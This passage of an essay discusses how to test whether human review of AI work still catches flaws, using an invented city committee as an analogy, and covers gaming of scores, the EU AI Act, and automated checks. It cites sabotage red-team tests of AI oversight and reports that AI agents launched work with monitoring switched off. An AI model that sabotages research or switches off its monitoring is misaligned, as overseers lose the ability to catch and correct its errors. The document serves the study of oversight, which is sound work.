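They also propose tracking how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking. The other measures cover only the proposals staff see, so staff could score perfectly while agents did more and more work that never required a proposal. A city has the same problem if officials can spend up to a limit without a vote and the limit keeps rising.

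### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

The tester should not report to the department that writes the proposals or to the chair of the committee under test, because both look better when the flaws are easy to find. In a city, the internal auditor could run the programme, give each member their own results in private and report the committee's rates to the council.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a reporting standard for AI companies. Companies would report their results to the government in confidence, publish them, or both, and outside assessors would check the results. Apollo already tests AI monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from such a standard. But there is a good argument for outside checks. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the most extensive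 independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted and one planned verification was dropped partway through.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies instruct an AI system to sabotage research in controlled tests, and report the share of attempts that their oversight catches. They expect companies with good results to publish them selectively. A breakdown by type of attack could also show an attacker where the defences are weak. Governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide a company doing much worse than the others.

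### When scores become targets

Once a committee's reputation depends on these numbers, its members have reasons to improve them without improving their scrutiny. If a council worries about a 95% approval rate, the committee can send back a few papers each month over their formatting. If the council counts overrides, members can make token objections and withdraw them at the next meeting. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers could change the outcome. An auditor could read a random sample of objections and count those that identified a real flaw and led to a correction.

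Leaked tests are harder to notice because they produce good scores. Suppose members have heard about three of the five planted flaws and catch all three, but catch only 40% of the others. The average score would be 76%, nearly twice their real catch rate. Ghanem advises keeping test material confidential and changing it regularly. A tester can also compare the catch rate on reused flaws with the rate on new ones. A large gap would suggest members had learned the test.

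Members might also run every paper, ordinary or planted, through a chatbot that finds planted flaws easily. That isn't cheating if the chatbot is equally good at finding flaws that weren't planted. If it is worse at finding those, the committee's score will improve more than its decisions do. The tester should therefore compare the score with an occasional retrospective audit.

The organisation can game the programme too. A company that has to publish its override share could plant absurd flaws, and a city manager could cancel a test in the busiest month. An outside body can prevent much of this by choosing the flaws and the dates.

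### What the law asks organisations to show

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Ghanem's summary, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively and to intervene in its operation or halt it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act's duties begin at different times for different systems, so an organisation should check the current text for the date that applies to it.

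An organisation could document its arrangements for oversight with training records and a diagram of who may stop the system. A catch rate, a log of overrides and the result of a halt drill would show whether those arrangements work. A council that uses an ordinary chatbot to draft a parking policy may well fall outside the high-risk rules, but it could keep the same records.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules for AI companies mostly do not require them to disclose how much research and decision-making they have handed to AI. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Those reports would show how much work had moved to AI, but not how well people were checking it.

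### Repair the review or replace it?

If the scores keep falling, an organisation can try to repair human review or rely on something else. Kasneci and Kasneci favour repair because, they argue, reviewers often fail for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or protection from pressure, all of which an organisation can provide. On this view, a low catch rate is a reason to fix those conditions rather than remove the reviewers, who are the people best placed to notice that something has gone wrong.

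Restoring full scrutiny takes more time as volume grows. To give all 85 papers in the fourth quarter a full review, each member of the invented committee would need 58 hours instead of 25. An AI company could not plausibly hire enough people to read tens of millions of transcripts a week. Human review also slows the work down. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

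In some cases, Ghanem would replace approval of each action with automated checks and firm limits. An accountable person would decide in advance what the system may do, and people would audit a sample of its actions afterwards. He expects this to catch more problems than individual approval when volume is high, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. The hypothesis would be wrong if reviewers' catch rate did not fall as their workload grew. In Anthropic's comparison, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which supports the use of automated checks, but the comparison did not test sampling.

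Automated checks can fail too, sometimes in the same places as the system they check. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched work with monitoring switched off. Ghanem prefers checks that do not depend on a similar AI model, such as a program that compares every district named in an ordinance with the zoning code. Such a program would have caught Kingsland's mistake every time, but it cannot decide whether the city should want large data centers. Ghanem leaves such choices to people, along with responsibility for the result and the power to stop the system.

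The best answer depends on the decision, which narrows the disagreement. Ghanem's most important criterion is whether an error can be undone. He also considers how much harm it would do, whether an independent check exists, how fast somebody must act and whether an attacker could influence the system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a split of this kind. After pausing some higher-risk training environments, the company resumed most of its training with an automated classifier, but kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them.

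The invented committee could divide its work in the same way. Suppose 55 of the 80 proposals in the fourth quarter are small purchases that the city can cancel within 30 days. Software checks each one against the budget, a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit set by the committee. Members then review the other 25 proposals, five randomly chosen purchases and the five test papers. That makes 35 papers at 43 minutes each, which is just enough for a full review. The tester should also plant flaws among the purchases, including a large contract that a department has split into several orders to stay under the limit.
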